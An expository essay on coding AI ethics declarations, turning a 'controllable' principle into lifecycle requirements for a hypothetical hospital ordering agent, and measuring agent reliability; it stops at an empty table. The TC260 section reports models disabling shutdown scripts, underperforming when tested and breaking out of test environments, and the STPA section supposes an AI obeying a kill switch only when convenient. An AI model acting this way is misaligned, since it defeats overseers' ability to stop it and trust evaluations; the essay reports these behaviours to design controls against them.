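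The United States had 167 of the occurrences and China had 27. Tidjon and Khomh present these figures as numbers of principles per country, but a country that publishes ten lists with the same five words will score 50. The totals mainly show who publishes most. The researchers also give a margin of error of 8.25% for their sample of 100. A margin of error assumes a random sample, whereas they had first selected documents for reliability, recency and diversity. (Their 29 countries include both the Netherlands and Amsterdam.)

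Many words also have two meanings, which a keyword search cannot distinguish. Zeng and colleagues give the example of "race", which means a contest between nations in one declaration and a ground of discrimination in another. "Control" is even more ambiguous. It can refer to control of machines, control of supply, or a person's control over her data, which they sensibly placed under privacy. Keyword counts are useful for finding relevant passages, but someone should still read them.

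### Sorting passages into themes by hand

A person who reads a passage can tell these meanings apart, so coding by hand solves part of the problem, but the themes can still be too broad. Hagendorff used 22 issues, with one row for "safety, cybersecurity" and another for "human oversight, control, auditing". He found the first in 15 of his 21 guidelines (71%) and the second in 12 (57%), so at least three guidelines include the first without the second.

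But his second row also combines control with auditing, even though an auditor who reads a system's logs a month later can't prevent what the system did. The Beijing and Asilomar principles have a mark in both rows, so they look identical in the table, although only the Beijing text names controllability.

Comparisons also depend on how much a document must say about an issue to earn a mark. Hagendorff required explicit discussion of at least a paragraph, except in guidelines so short that they consist of brief mentions. Microsoft's 75 words could hardly have earned any marks without this exception, but it means that a phrase that counts for Microsoft would not count in the longest document, a guideline of more than 108,000 words from the engineers' association IEEE. Hagendorff published both the rule and the word counts, so readers can take this difference into account.

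Readers should search the declarations themselves before relying on a claim that none of them mentions a topic, because even careful readers make mistakes. Hagendorff wrote that none of the guidelines discusses existential threats, yet the Asilomar principles, which he included, call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks".

Jobin and colleagues found eleven ethical principles in their 84 documents. The closest to control of risks is non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm, which they found in 60 documents. That is also 71%, but it measures something different from Hagendorff's figure. Their theme includes safety, security, harm, precaution, prevention and bodily integrity, and they report that harm in the documents mainly means discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily harm. A declaration could therefore be one of the 60 because it opposes discrimination, even if it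 doesn't mention whether the system works.

Jobin and colleagues do not list controllability among the codes for any of their eleven principles. Their sample includes Japan's draft guidelines of 2017, which make controllability a separate principle, but they cite these guidelines among the documents with general calls for safety and security. Readers therefore cannot tell from the totals that the Japanese panel asked for more than that.

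### Fitting clauses into a fixed scheme

Researchers using a fixed scheme choose the headings first and then try to fit each clause under one. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) uses five headings: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability (whether people can understand a system and hold someone accountable for it). It tabulates five sets of principles under these headings and concludes that an emerging consensus now extends beyond the Western world to Beijing.

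One comparison table lists the "Control Risks" clause of the Beijing AI Principles under non-maleficence, next to the OECD's principle of robustness, security and safety. The placement is defensible, since the clause is about preventing harm. But the table's summary of the clause mentions only robustness and reliability, and leaves out maturity and controllability. The OECD's heading also lacks these two properties, so the clauses look more alike in the table than they are.

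One could also classify controllability under autonomy, because a person who can't stop a system has lost the power to decide. A careful coder would put a controllability clause under both headings. Morley and colleagues likewise put the OECD's principle of human-centred values and fairness under both autonomy and justice.

A fixed set of headings makes it easy to compare texts of different lengths and styles, and to see which headings a text doesn't address. It is bad at revealing disagreement, because two clauses under the same heading count as agreement even if they require different things. In a footnote that deserves as much weight as the table, Morley and colleagues call the consensus fragile because the drafters use different terms and may not mean the same thing by them.

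### Percentages of mentions

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, compares texts from the EU, the United States, China and the IEEE published between 2017 and 2024. Du coded the texts under six headings, including ethical principles and risk management, and reports results as shares of mentions. For example, binding legislation makes up 37.9% of the mentions of regulatory approaches in the Chinese texts. Du describes this as an overwhelming emphasis, although most of the mentions were of other approaches.

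A share of mentions can mislead even when the counting is accurate. Suppose a Chinese text mentions controllability ten times among 100 mentions of principles, while a European text mentions it 20 times among 400. The Chinese share is 10% and the European share is 5%, although the European text mentions it twice as many times. If the European drafters added a long chapter on privacy, the European share would fall further, even if their commitments on controllability stayed the same. Growth rates can mislead in a similar way. Du reports a 50% increase in China's binding approaches, which could be a rise from two rules to three or from 40 to 60.

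The kind of document also affects how often a term is mentioned. Du's sources include the EU's AI Act, an American executive order, a Chinese development plan and a set of engineering standards. Legislators repeat defined terms across articles because courts will read them closely, but a plan doesn't need this repetition. A gap in the number of mentions may therefore reflect the difference between a law and a plan rather than one between Europe and China.

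Chinese texts are also hard to compare because they often use the stock phrase 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*), or "safe and controllable". If a researcher counts the phrase as one principle, nobody can later separate the countries that want protected systems from those that want systems people can stop. Counting it as two principles makes a stock phrase look like two commitments. It is safer to record the phrase in its own category, and to code controllability only where the drafters also say what someone must be able to do.

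### Measuring agreement between coders

If two people apply the same codebook to the same clauses and disagree, either the rules are unclear or the clauses are. Suppose coders A and B each read 40 clauses and decide whether each one promises controllability:

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| A says no | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

They agree on 30 of the 40 clauses, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.75. Some of that would happen by luck. Coder A says yes to 60% of the clauses and coder B to 55%. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said yes to 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of the clauses and no to 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.51. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement the coders achieved:

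κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly want about 0.8 for firm conclusions and accept about 0.67 for tentative ones. These thresholds are conventions, but 0.49 is well below both.

Such disagreement can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose that 20 of the clauses are Chinese and 20 are American, and that both coders find a promise of controllability in nine clauses from each country. Coder A alone finds one in six more Chinese clauses, perhaps because A counts every mention of "controllable", and coder B alone finds one in four more American clauses, perhaps because B counts "human oversight". A's totals are then 15 Chinese clauses and nine American ones, while B's are nine Chinese and 13 American. Either coder, working alone, could have published a clear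 result that contradicted the other's.

Forty clauses are also too few to estimate kappa precisely. An approximate standard error is

√( p_o(1 − p_o) / (n(1 − p_e)²) ) = √( 0.1875 / (40 × 0.2401) ) ≈ 0.14

where n is the number of clauses. The 95% range therefore runs from about 0.22 to 0.76, so the true agreement could be anywhere from poor to fairly good.

Rare codes need particular care because they will look the most reliable if a researcher reports only the percentage of agreement. Suppose that only a few of 40 clauses concern retirement of a system. Both coders say yes to one clause and no to 36, A alone says yes to one, and B alone says yes to two. They agree on 92.5% of the clauses, but chance alone would produce agreement of about 88%, so kappa is only 0.36. Most of the agreement is about clauses that obviously have nothing to do with retirement.

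When kappa is low, the coders should discuss their disagreements, rewrite the rule and test it on new clauses, because if they recode the old ones they will mostly be remembering what they agreed in the discussion. The coders also have to work independently from the start. In Jobin and colleagues' study of 84 documents, one researcher tagged all the relevant text, producing 3,457 codes, and two researchers then grouped the codes into principles. The second researcher could check the grouping, but would have had difficulty noticing that the first had tagged a passage about stopping a system as "safety". The paper reports no measure of agreement for either step.

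A language model can also work as a coder, which makes it practical to code thousands of clauses, but it needs the same test. People should code a random sample of the clauses, and the researchers should calculate kappa between the people and the model, separately for each language and each code. A second run of the same model can't serve as the second coder, because both runs will tend to make the same mistakes. With famous texts, the model may also repeat what commentators said about a clause instead of applying the codebook. It was probably trained on the Beijing AI Principles, for example, and on many commentaries on them. Mixing in some invented clauses, which nobody has commented on, would help to reveal this.

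The final report should let a reader check any total against the clauses behind it, so it needs to include the list of documents with their dates and languages, the codebook, every coded clause, and the kappa for each code before the coders discussed their differences. It should count declarations rather than mentions, and give separate figures for declarations that name controllability, those that make it a duty, and those that specify who may stop the system. Otherwise, readers could mistake wide use of the word for agreement that controllability is a duty.

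## How to turn the principle into requirements for each stage of a system's life

A developer who reads that AI systems should be "reliable and controllable" still doesn't know what to build, and an inspector doesn't know what to check. Someone has to list the harms that the principle should prevent, find the actions that could lead to each harm, and write a rule against each action. Every rule then needs an owner, a test, and a stage in the system's life by which it must be in force.

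A team that starts instead from an adjective such as "reliable" tends to pick something it already measures, such as the hours per month that the system is running. That number can be high even when the system orders the wrong drugs.

A hypothetical hospital buys an AI agent to order its medical supplies. The agent reads the stock database, predicts what the wards will use, chooses among approved suppliers and sends about 200 orders a day. A purchasing manager sets its budget, watches its orders on a screen and can stop the agent. The hospital can cancel or return most of what the agent orders, such as gloves and saline. About six orders a day can't be reversed, such as those for a hip implant made to one patient's measurements or a radioactive tracer that decays within hours.

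### Finding the unsafe actions

Safety engineers can do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that safety-critical industries have used for decades. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which the people or machines that should have kept a system within safe limits didn't do so. This can happen even if every part works as designed, whereas older methods mostly look for the part that broke.

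The analysis has four steps. Analysts first identify losses, which are outcomes in the world they want to prevent, and hazards, which are system states that can lead to them. For example, a patient's death because a ward has no oxygen masks is a loss, and a stock of masks below two days' use is a hazard.

They then draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. In the hospital, the manager controls the agent, which controls the stock. The hospital's analysts have to examine both relationships. Barrett and colleagues covered only the first kind, in which a person controls a process that contains AI, and only during operation.

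In the third step, they go through every command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| How a command can be unsafe | The agent's order | The manager's stop command |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The agent doesn't reorder masks as stock runs low | The agent orders everything twice and the manager doesn't stop it |
| Given when not needed | The agent orders a second implant for the same patient | The manager stops all ordering while casualties are arriving from a train crash |
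| Given at the wrong time | The order misses the last delivery before a holiday | The stop command arrives after the suppliers have shipped |
| Lasting for the wrong time | The agent keeps repeating an epidemic order after the epidemic | The stop lapses when the agent restarts overnight |

Barrett and colleagues expect the last two kinds to be particularly hard to handle, because AI systems can work much faster than the people who control them. If a fault makes the agent send 20 orders a minute and the manager takes 15 minutes to notice, the agent will have sent 300 orders before she uses the stop command.

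The final step is to work out why each unsafe command might occur. Suppose the stock database counts single masks, while the supplier sells boxes of 50. An agent that needs 200 masks orders 200 boxes and receives 10,000 masks. The agent, the database and the supplier's website have all worked as designed, so checking each one for faults would not reveal the cause.

In another scenario, from Barrett and colleagues' tables, an AI system has goals its designer didn't intend, and it obeys a kill switch only when that doesn't interfere with its goals. If the hospital's developer trained the agent only to avoid shortages, the agent might treat a stop command as another cause of shortages.

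The analysts then reverse each unsafe action to get a rule. For example, "the agent doesn't reorder masks as stock runs low" becomes "the agent must reorder masks before stock falls below two days' use".

The method has limits, most of which Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. They did not compare it with other methods, they know of no technique that is certain to find every hazard, and they left out systems with several AI agents and systems that improve themselves. STPA also doesn't show how often an unsafe action will happen, so the hospital has to get its error rate from another source. It is still a better starting point than a declaration. Barrett and colleagues list vague guidance among the causes of lost control, because regulators may describe safety in terms too general for an operator to apply.

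### China's framework, version by version

China has specified what its declarations require in more detail than most governments have. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each version classifies risks and sets out technical and organisational measures against them. TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body.

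The first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use. The second group includes the possibility that AI will one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. The framework lists only two measures against that group: filtering training data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination, and equipping systems in key sectors, including those that affect people's health, with "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". A hospital would therefore need emergency controls, but its engineers would have to decide what these controls do and how fast they act.

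Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, with finer risk classes and principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260 also extended the loss-of-control scenario, which now began with a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in the AI's intelligence, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. It added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to the framework's basic principles.

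TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes industry reports of models that avoided shutdown by altering or disabling the script meant to stop them. Other models reportedly performed worse on purpose when they detected that they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 concluded that such behaviour makes AI systems harder to control and interrupt, and safety evaluations harder to trust.

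If the agent itself has to carry out the stop command, the command works only as long as the agent obeys. It is safer for the hospital to stop the agent from outside, by making the ordering system reject anything from the agent's account.

TC260 also reorganised its guidelines, which version 1.0 grouped by audience (developers, service providers, users in key areas and general users). Version 3.0 groups them by stage of work, from research and development, through building and deploying an application, to operating and using it. This suits organisations that do more than one of these jobs. For example, a hospital's IT department that adapts, installs and runs an agent could look up what applies at each stage.

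Retirement has also entered the picture. The lifecycle in 1.0 ended with maintenance. Under 3.0, companies should build safety into design, development, launch, operation and exit, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio. The appendix on agents has more detail. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a commentary on a South Korean news site, lists four of its demands:

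- Each agent gets its own identity.
- It has only the permissions it needs.
- A person approves its high-risk operations.
- When an organisation retires an agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and clears any processes still running.

The commentary compares this to personnel management, which includes hiring, delegated authority, sign-off and departure. The comparison is a good guide to the paperwork, since most hospitals already have a procedure for closing the accounts of people who leave. It is a weaker guide to incentives, because fear of dismissal restrains an employee but probably not an agent.

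TC260 grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. OhmyNews reports five grades, with detailed rules for each industry to follow. Under the third criterion, an ordering agent's grade should rise if 1,000 hospitals adopt it, even if its code hasn't changed, because one fault could then leave all of them without supplies.

Version 3.0 combines self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators, according to Li Yangchun, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies quoted by CNR. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, said that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. A company that wants to follow the framework closely may therefore have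 no recognised test to use in these areas.

Some parts of the framework don't concern control of a machine. TC260 classes supply cut-offs caused by other countries' export restrictions as an inherent safety risk, as it did in version 1.0. According to OhmyNews, the principles for trustworthy AI in the last appendix include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. A hospital can't test an ordering agent for respect for sovereignty, though it might reasonably plan for a foreign supplier withdrawing its model.

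The framework isn't binding. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) describes its aim as promoting consensus and the ability to prevent risks. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a benchmark in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), and said that regulators may follow it when they oversee companies. A company that doesn't follow it will probably have trouble with an inspector who uses it as a checklist.

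### Chinese rules for agents

China's policy on agents, dated 8 May 2026, treats "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first Chinese text to treat agents as a subject of governance in their own right, rather than as another use of language models. In the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, the policy defines agents as systems that can autonomously perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute, all of which the hospital's agent does.

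The four abilities that the policy asks developers to improve correspond well to the hospital's control structure:

- To discover a bad order, the manager needs a screen that shows orders as they happen.
- To intervene, she needs a way to hold an order.
- To block further orders, she needs the ordering system to reject the agent's account.
- To recover, she needs to be able to cancel, return or replace what the agent has bought.

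The hospital can't reverse some orders once they go out, so a person has to decide on them beforehand. This is the best reason to require approval for irreversible orders and not for the rest.

Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an analysis by lawyers, describes the May text as a policy document, so a company that ignores it has not necessarily broken a law. Chinese standards also differ in force, as their prefixes show. The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) has the prefix T, which marks a voluntary standard from an association. The standard on agent identities that OhmyNews mentions has the prefix GB/Z, which marks national guidance. China has also begun to draft a national standard on agent safety that would be mandatory, with the prefix GB alone.

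Until it exists, companies can borrow requirements from one another. DeepSeek's guidance recommends restricting agents' permissions, isolating complex tasks and requiring human approval for significant operations, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. Someone has to define "significant" before anyone can program it, whereas a hospital can list the items its suppliers won't take back.

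### European duties and international processes

The EU's AI Act makes similar steps legal duties for providers of systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout the lifecycle. They must identify known and foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. Defining the thresholds beforehand matters most, because a developer who has already seen the results can choose thresholds that the system meets.

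Article 14 covers controllability. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar means that halts it in a safe state. Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the lifecycle. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The three articles cover three of the four properties in the Beijing clause. The fourth, maturity, would add a record of earlier use, which the articles do not require.

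These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients, so the program from earlier sections that sorts incoming patients would probably qualify. The ordering agent probably wouldn't, because purchasing isn't on the list, even though a missing mask can kill a patient just as a triage mistake can. A European hospital could still copy the three articles into its contract with the agent's developer.

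Two international reference texts cover how an organisation should run the whole process. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework has four functions: an organisation *maps* the setting and the possible harms, *measures* the risks, *manages* them, and *governs* the work by setting policies and making people responsible. Unlike most of the declarations, the framework also calls for assigning responsibility for deactivating a system that misbehaves and having a procedure for retiring systems safely.

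ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for management systems. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, selects controls, audits itself, and has its managers review the results and make improvements. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does this, but the certificate doesn't cover its products. A certified developer could still sell an agent that gets one order in ten wrong, if the developer had assessed and accepted that risk under its own procedure.

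### Gaps in risk management

Processes like these were already common in other industries, and general-purpose AI fits them badly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a paper hosted by the University of Oxford, went through five stages of risk management: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. They sorted the problems they found into three kinds:

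- Scientists or engineers have not reached a consensus.
- The practices of AI companies conflict with established risk management.
- People agree on what to do but do it badly or not at all.

The three categories need different remedies, since more research won't help if a company already knows what to do but doesn't do it. An auditor who finds an unmet requirement can use the same categories to decide whom to approach.

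General-purpose models pose a problem at the very beginning. Established methods start from a system's intended use, because that determines which harms to look for. According to Ziosi and colleagues, ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, mainly address narrow AI, which has a specific intended use. A general-purpose model can write both poems and computer viruses, so its developer can't list the harms of its intended use in the same way. The hospital can list what could go wrong because it has given the model one job, but it still inherits faults that only the model's developer could have found.

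The choice of standard also affects what counts as treating a risk. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad, and allows an organisation to treat a risk by passing it to someone else. If the hospital buys insurance against the cost of shortages, it has treated the risk under this standard, but its patients are no safer. Ziosi and colleagues preferred the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, in which risk is the probability and severity of harm, and they left out measures that don't reduce harm. Anyone who applies a control-of-risks clause should do the same, because such clauses exist to protect people.

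Ziosi and colleagues warn that a stage may have few listed problems only because people understand it too poorly to describe what is wrong. They don't propose solutions, and not all 29 authors endorse everything in the paper.

### How strict to be

None of these texts specifies how strict a requirement should be. *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, a set of Beijing principles that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Xiaomi and others endorsed, comes closest among the declarations. Under its own "Control risks" heading, it requires products for children to meet "higher standards" of maturity, robustness, reliability, controllability, safety and security. The original Beijing clause sets no level for any of these, so "higher" has no fixed baseline, but developers must still require more of the children's version of a product than of the adult version.

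The stated reason is that researchers are still studying how AI affects children, and that children's thinking and behaviour are highly uncertain. This is an argument about lack of knowledge, not a claim that harm to a child is worse. If lack of knowledge is the problem, longer trials and closer supervision would help more than a lower error rate, because they add to that knowledge.

A hospital can put numbers on strictness with a simple model. If the agent places N orders a year, a share p of them are wrong, and a wrong order has a chance h of harming a patient, the expected number of patients harmed each year is

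N × p × h.

At 200 orders a day, N is 73,000. If p is one in 1,000, there will be 73 wrong orders a year. Most will cause only annoyance, because staff will notice them or find a substitute. If h is also one in 1,000, the expected harm is 0.073 patients a year, or about one patient every 14 years.

Supplies for newborns have fewer substitutes, because a breathing tube for an adult is of no use to a baby. If h is one in 100 for these items, the hospital has to lower p to one in 10,000 to keep the risk per order the same. This gives "higher standards" a definite meaning, although h is a guess at first, and the hospital should correct it by recording near misses.

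A stricter limit can also exclude an agent that would be an improvement. If the hospital's own staff get five orders in 1,000 wrong, an agent that gets two in 1,000 wrong would still fail the test. Even so, I would advise against requiring only that a hospital's agent do better than people, because an agent can repeat one mistake in every order until somebody stops it, whereas staff make scattered mistakes and notice one another's.

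Controls can also vary in strictness within a single system. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, the second part of the lawyers' analysis, suggests four grades of agent. The top grade includes agents that make payments or carry out transactions with outsiders, so the hospital's agent would belong there. For human oversight, the lawyers recommend spot checks afterwards when the risk is low and confirmation at key points when it is medium. When the risk is high or the action is irreversible, they recommend approval beforehand, review by two people, or having a person carry out the action.

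It makes sense to apply that second scale to each order rather than to the agent as a whole. If the manager spent two minutes on each of 200 orders, approval would take her almost seven hours a day, and she would soon approve orders without reading them. Reviewing only the six irreversible orders would take 12 minutes. The lawyers also recommend regular audits of whether approvals are effective, to catch approvals given without reading.

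### Six requirements for the hospital

The table lists the hospital's requirements, one for each stage. Each requirement's owner is a person in a named job, because one person is easier to reach at night than a committee.

| Stage | Requirement | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The agent cannot send an irreversible order until a purchasing manager approves it | Head of purchasing | Testers have the agent attempt 100 such orders, and none reaches a supplier without approval |
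| Training | The agent flags, and doesn't order, any item whose unit in the database differs from the supplier's | Developer's lead engineer | Testers plant 500 mismatches, and the agent flags them all |
| Testing | Fewer than one order in 1,000 is wrong | Hospital's quality manager | Experienced buyers judge the agent's orders on the hospital's own records |
| Release | For eight weeks the agent only proposes orders, and staff send them | Hospital's operations director | Staff record every proposal they reject or change |
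| Operation | The manager on duty can halt all the agent's orders within one minute, and staff can then order by hand | Head of purchasing | Stop drills |
| Retirement | On its last day, the hospital withdraws the agent's credentials and cancels or takes over its open orders | Head of IT | Testers try the old credentials, and suppliers confirm that nothing is outstanding |

Permissions should enforce the design requirement. The agent's account can't send an irreversible order, so the hold doesn't depend on whether the agent follows instructions. The agent must also not decide which orders are irreversible, or it could get around the hold by calling an implant returnable. The head of purchasing should keep the list that classifies items, and any item not on it should count as irreversible.

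The training requirement deals with the boxes of masks. It requires robustness to one named disturbance rather than in "any circumstances". The hospital will add other disturbances to the requirement as it finds them, such as misspelled product names or a stock count of minus three.

The limit on wrong orders needs a definition of "wrong". An order is wrong if the item, quantity or delivery address is wrong, or if it comes too late to prevent a shortage. On that definition alone, an agent that ordered nothing would have a perfect record. Orders that the agent should have placed but didn't must therefore count as wrong too, and the hospital has to include them in the total. The first row of the STPA table makes this omission hard to miss, since it covers commands that are missing when needed. (How many test orders it takes to support a figure of one in 1,000 is a question of statistics, which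 the next section takes up.)

The eight-week trial provides maturity, meaning experience with the system in the place where people will use it. At 200 proposals a day, the hospital can compare the agent's choice with its staff's decision in 11,200 cases. If the trial runs from June to July, none of those cases will come from the flu season, so the hospital should watch the agent more closely in its first winter.

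The stop requirement has two parts because of the train crash in the STPA table. A stop that leaves the wards with no way to order supplies replaces one hazard with another. Staff should therefore practise ordering by hand, because they will forget how if the agent works well.

The agent could pass all six tests even if the hospital had chosen the wrong requirements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates specification and validation, which concern the purpose of a system, from verification, which concerns whether it works as specified. If the hospital specified that wards should never run out of anything, the agent could meet that requirement by ordering far more stock than the wards could store. A nurse who read the requirements before the developer did would probably notice this problem.

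The stages also repeat. When the developer replaces the underlying model, the hospital has a new agent under the same name, and the test results apply only to the previous one. The contract should require the developer to announce such changes in advance, so that the hospital can repeat the tests before it lets the new version send orders.

Retirement is the easiest stage to neglect because by then everyone is busy with the replacement. But the old agent may have left a monthly order running with a supplier, and its account may still have permission to spend money. Someone who finds the password could use the account for months, because nobody would be watching the orders after the screen used to monitor the agent was gone.

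## How to measure maturity, robustness and reliability

A supplier who claims that its agent gets fewer than one order in 1,000 wrong may have tested 50 orders or 50,000. The hospital needs to know how many are enough. Reliability is a rate, so measuring it requires repeated trials. Measuring robustness requires further trials under conditions that testers deliberately make worse. Assessing maturity requires a record of real use, which laboratory tests cannot provide.

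### Choosing what to count

Besides defining success and the test conditions, testers have to choose the unit for measuring reliability before the first trial, because the same agent can score very differently in different units. Suppose the ordering agent takes ten actions per order, such as reading the stock level and comparing prices, gets 99.9% of them right and never repairs a mistake. It then gets 99% of its orders right. With 200 orders spread evenly over the day, 92% of hours pass without a wrong order, but only 13% of days do. The supplier will probably advertise the 99.9%, but the hospital's limit is per order, and this agent exceeds it tenfold.

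Reliability falls as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes only about 37% of 100-step tasks. To fail fewer than one such task in 1,000, it would have to get fewer than one step in 100,000 wrong. These figures assume that errors are independent and that each one ruins the task. If the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Testers can't measure this recovery by scoring single steps, so they should run whole tasks.

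### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

The hospital therefore needs about 3,000 trials without an error, or 15 days of orders, to support a limit of one wrong order in 1,000. After only 100 such trials, the failure rate could still be 3%.

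However, a test that allows no errors can reject an agent that is reliable enough. An agent that gets one order in 2,000 wrong is well within the limit, yet it would get through 3,000 orders without an error only 22% of the time. A longer test that allows a few errors is fairer. Over the 11,200 proposals of the eight-week trial, the hospital could accept up to five wrong ones and still be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. The same agent would pass this test about half the time. The hospital has to fix the length of the trial and the number of allowed errors in advance, because otherwise it could keep extending the trial until the result looked good.

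Stricter limits quickly become impractical to test. For newborns' supplies, the hospital wanted fewer than one wrong order in 10,000, and demonstrating that rate requires 30,000 trials without an error. If the agent places ten such orders a day, the trials would take more than eight years.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers sometimes report how often an agent solves a task in at least one of several attempts. An agent with a 60% chance of success per attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but only an 8% chance of succeeding in all five. A programmer who can run five versions of some code and keep the one that works may reasonably care about the 99%. The 8% matters more to a hospital that uses an agent to order implants, because it can't send five orders for an implant and keep the best one.

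Real attempts are not independent, though. METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do by themselves, examined GPT-5's performance on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would be expected to succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of tasks. A buyer can benefit from this clustering by giving the agent the tasks it always gets right and keeping the others for staff, provided that someone can tell them apart in advance.

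### What the Princeton study measured

Most benchmarks report one success rate from one run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) instead tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, five times on every task. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles an airline's customers. The study also reworded the instructions, injected technical faults, changed data formats, and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer.

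From these runs they computed twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For consistency of outcome, they took the share p̂ of successful runs on each task and averaged

(2p̂ − 1)²

over all tasks. A task on which the agent succeeds in five runs out of five scores 1, four out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five scores 0.04. Zero out of five also scores 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. (An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, until several readers noticed.)

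Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of new models had brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed on a second run at tasks they had already solved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, and the most accurate agent ranks third for reliability.

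The contrast comes partly from how the overall score is calculated. The score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. On robustness, the last-placed agent scores 0.92 and the leader 0.94, so a third of the overall score had almost no room to improve. About three quarters of the gap between the two agents comes from predictability, which measures how well an agent's confidence matches its results. An overall score of 0.87 also doesn't mean that the agent succeeds 87% of the time. The consistency results are firmer evidence because they come directly from repeating the same task.

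The predictability results matter to a manager who plans to check only the orders an agent is unsure about. Recent models are better *calibrated*, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every order is perfectly calibrated, and the manager still can't tell which orders to check. For that, she needs *discrimination*, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Discrimination has not noticeably improved on GAIA, and it has got worse in some of the newest models.

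Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and they tried only one software set-up on each. The airline set has only 26 tasks, so even an agent that solved them all could have a true failure rate of up to 11% on similar tasks.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's *time horizon* measures how success falls as tasks get longer. The length of a task is the time that a human expert needs for it, not the time that the agent takes. For each model, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

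1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

At t = h the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the rate of success falls around that point. The 80% horizon is the length at which the chance is 80%, or h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, lists both horizons for recent models, taken from METR's data file on 6 October 2026. Brackets show the 95% ranges, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

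| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
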